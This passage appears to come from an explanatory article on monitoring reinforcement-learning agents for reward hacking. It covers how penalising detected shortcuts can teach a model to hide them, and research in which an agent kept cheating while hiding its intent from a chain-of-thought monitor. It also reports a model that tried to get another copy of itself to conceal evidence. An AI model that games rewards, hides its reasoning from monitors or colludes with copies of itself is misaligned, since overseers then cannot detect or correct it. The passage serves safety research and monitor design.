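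The monitor can also flag a legitimate solution by mistake. Failing or penalising that run trains the policy away from good work, while discarding it only wastes the rollout. A reasonable rule is to penalise confirmed shortcuts and discard uncertain cases. But if the monitor discards failed runs too, a policy that is about to fail could avoid a negative advantage by doing something suspicious, just as it could by running out the clock when timeouts are ignored. The developer can prevent this by keeping the zero reward for any run that failed the task's own verifier.

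### Whether penalties teach concealment

Penalising the shortcuts a monitor detects may teach the policy to hide them rather than stop taking them. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one takes a shortcut openly and gets a reward of −1, another takes one undetected and gets 1, and the other six fail without taking a shortcut and get 0. GRPO gives the undetected shortcut an advantage of +2 and the open one −2, so the update reinforces hidden cheating while discouraging open cheating.

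In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to read a coding agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, and look for plans to cheat. This worked better than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs. But when they included the monitor's verdicts in the reward and trained the agent heavily on it, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

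*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why developers might choose not to score a model's reasoning. If training rewards only the final output, the reasoning can still contain information that the model is under pressure to keep out of the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Scoring the reasoning puts the model under the same pressure to keep that information out of its reasoning.

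The objection applies less strongly to the Qwen team's monitor, which checks commands, network requests and files for evidence. A policy can stop mentioning a plan and still carry it out, but if it stops making a network request, it has to find another route to the answer. Such routes may exist, which is another reason to audit runs the monitor didn't flag.

METR similarly finds GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

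METR lists OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought among the practices that support its confidence. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Developers can break such a policy by accident, because the graders used in training are often language models that read transcripts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a lapse at OpenAI, in which graders scored the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. OpenAI argued that this hadn't damaged monitors' ability to detect problems, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The case suggests that some accidental exposure may do little harm, but it doesn't establish how much is safe. Developers can reduce the risk by having the harness remove the reasoning before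 a transcript reaches any grader, and by testing that this works.

OpenAI has since added requirements for training as a whole. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These measurements could reveal that a model is increasingly hiding misbehaviour, if the tests include misbehaviour that the developer can confirm in another way. Planted shortcuts would work, because the file log shows that the agent opened the solution even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

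A developer can also keep one monitor that reads the reasoning but never affects the reward. Discarding the runs it flags would break this separation. The discarded runs would receive no negative advantage, while runs that cheated successfully without mentioning it in their reasoning would stay in the group and receive a positive advantage. Using the monitor's findings to repair the environment or the verifier is safer, because the shortcut then stops working for every run, including those that conceal it.
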